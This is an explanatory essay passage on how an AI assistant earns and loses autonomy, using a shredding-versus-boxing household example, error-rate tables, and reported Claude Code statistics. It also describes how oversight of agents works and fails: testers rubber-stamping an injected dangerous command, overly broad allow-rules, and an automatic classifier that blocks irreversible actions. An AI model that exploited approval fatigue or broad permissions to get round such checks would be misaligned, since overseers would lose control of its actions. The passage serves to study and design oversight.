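The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. A designer can therefore let even a very capable assistant carry mugs without asking but require it to ask before shredding anything.

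The evidence it needs for each permission depends on how often it can afford to be wrong. In this table, an assistant at the highest acceptable error rate would have at most a 5% chance of making that many correct predictions in a row:

| Permission | Highest acceptable error rate | Correct predictions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Box piles instead of leaving them | 75% | 3 |
| Shred piles without asking, if a mistake loses 100 | 3% | 99 |
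| Shred piles without asking, if a mistake loses 1,000 | 0.3% | About 1,000 |

The assistant can collect this evidence without shredding anything. Before the person decides what to do with a pile, the assistant records whether it would shred the pile. Only the piles it would have shredded count, because recognizing obvious keepsakes is little evidence that it can choose what to shred. If it makes one mistake, it needs 157 predictions instead of 99. A single household may never produce 1,000 important piles. If so, the assistant should keep asking about them.

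People don't usually extend permission this carefully. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every step. Part of the change may also be because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session.

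People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a misunderstanding. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% happened because the person had changed the requirements.

Approval is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful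 than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

At that rate, an assistant's record of approvals is almost no evidence that its requests are safe. Suppose 5% of its requests are harmful, and the person approves every safe one and 86.4% of the harmful ones. An approved request still has a 4.3% chance of being harmful. An assistant should therefore earn permission through decisions that the person made themselves or clearly examined. It also makes sense to ask for approval of a whole plan, since people examine plans more closely than single steps.

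Permissions can also be much wider than they look. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allowed some commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Permission to tidy the papers on the desk is also too wide if it covers both boxing and shredding them.

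In the automatic mode that Anthropic introduced as the default in August 2026, a separate program checks each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an agent that can't make progress goes back to asking for approval.

### Returning to caution

Permission should expire if the assistant gets no new evidence, because the person's preferences may have changed. A simple way to allow for this is to assume a small chance h each day that the preference has changed, and to move the belief b slightly back towards the starting belief b₀:

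new belief = (1 − h) · b + h · b₀

Suppose the assistant initially believed with probability 0.8 that old newsletters are junk, now believes it with probability 0.99, and h is 1%. After 12 days without new evidence, its belief falls to 0.968, below the 0.97 needed to shred them without asking. It should then ask again before shredding, but it can keep carrying mugs.

The assistant should lose permission to act faster than it gains it. If it is right about shredding 97% of the time, there is only about a 3% chance that the person would overrule two or more of its last ten predictions. Two overruled predictions out of ten are therefore a good reason to suspend its permission to shred until it knows whether the person has changed their mind or it has misunderstood this kind of paper.

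A new task can make an old permission unsafe even if the person's preferences haven't changed. Someone who has thrown away old receipts all year may need them all when they start a tax return. The assistant should then treat receipts as a new kind of paper until it has seen what the person does with them.
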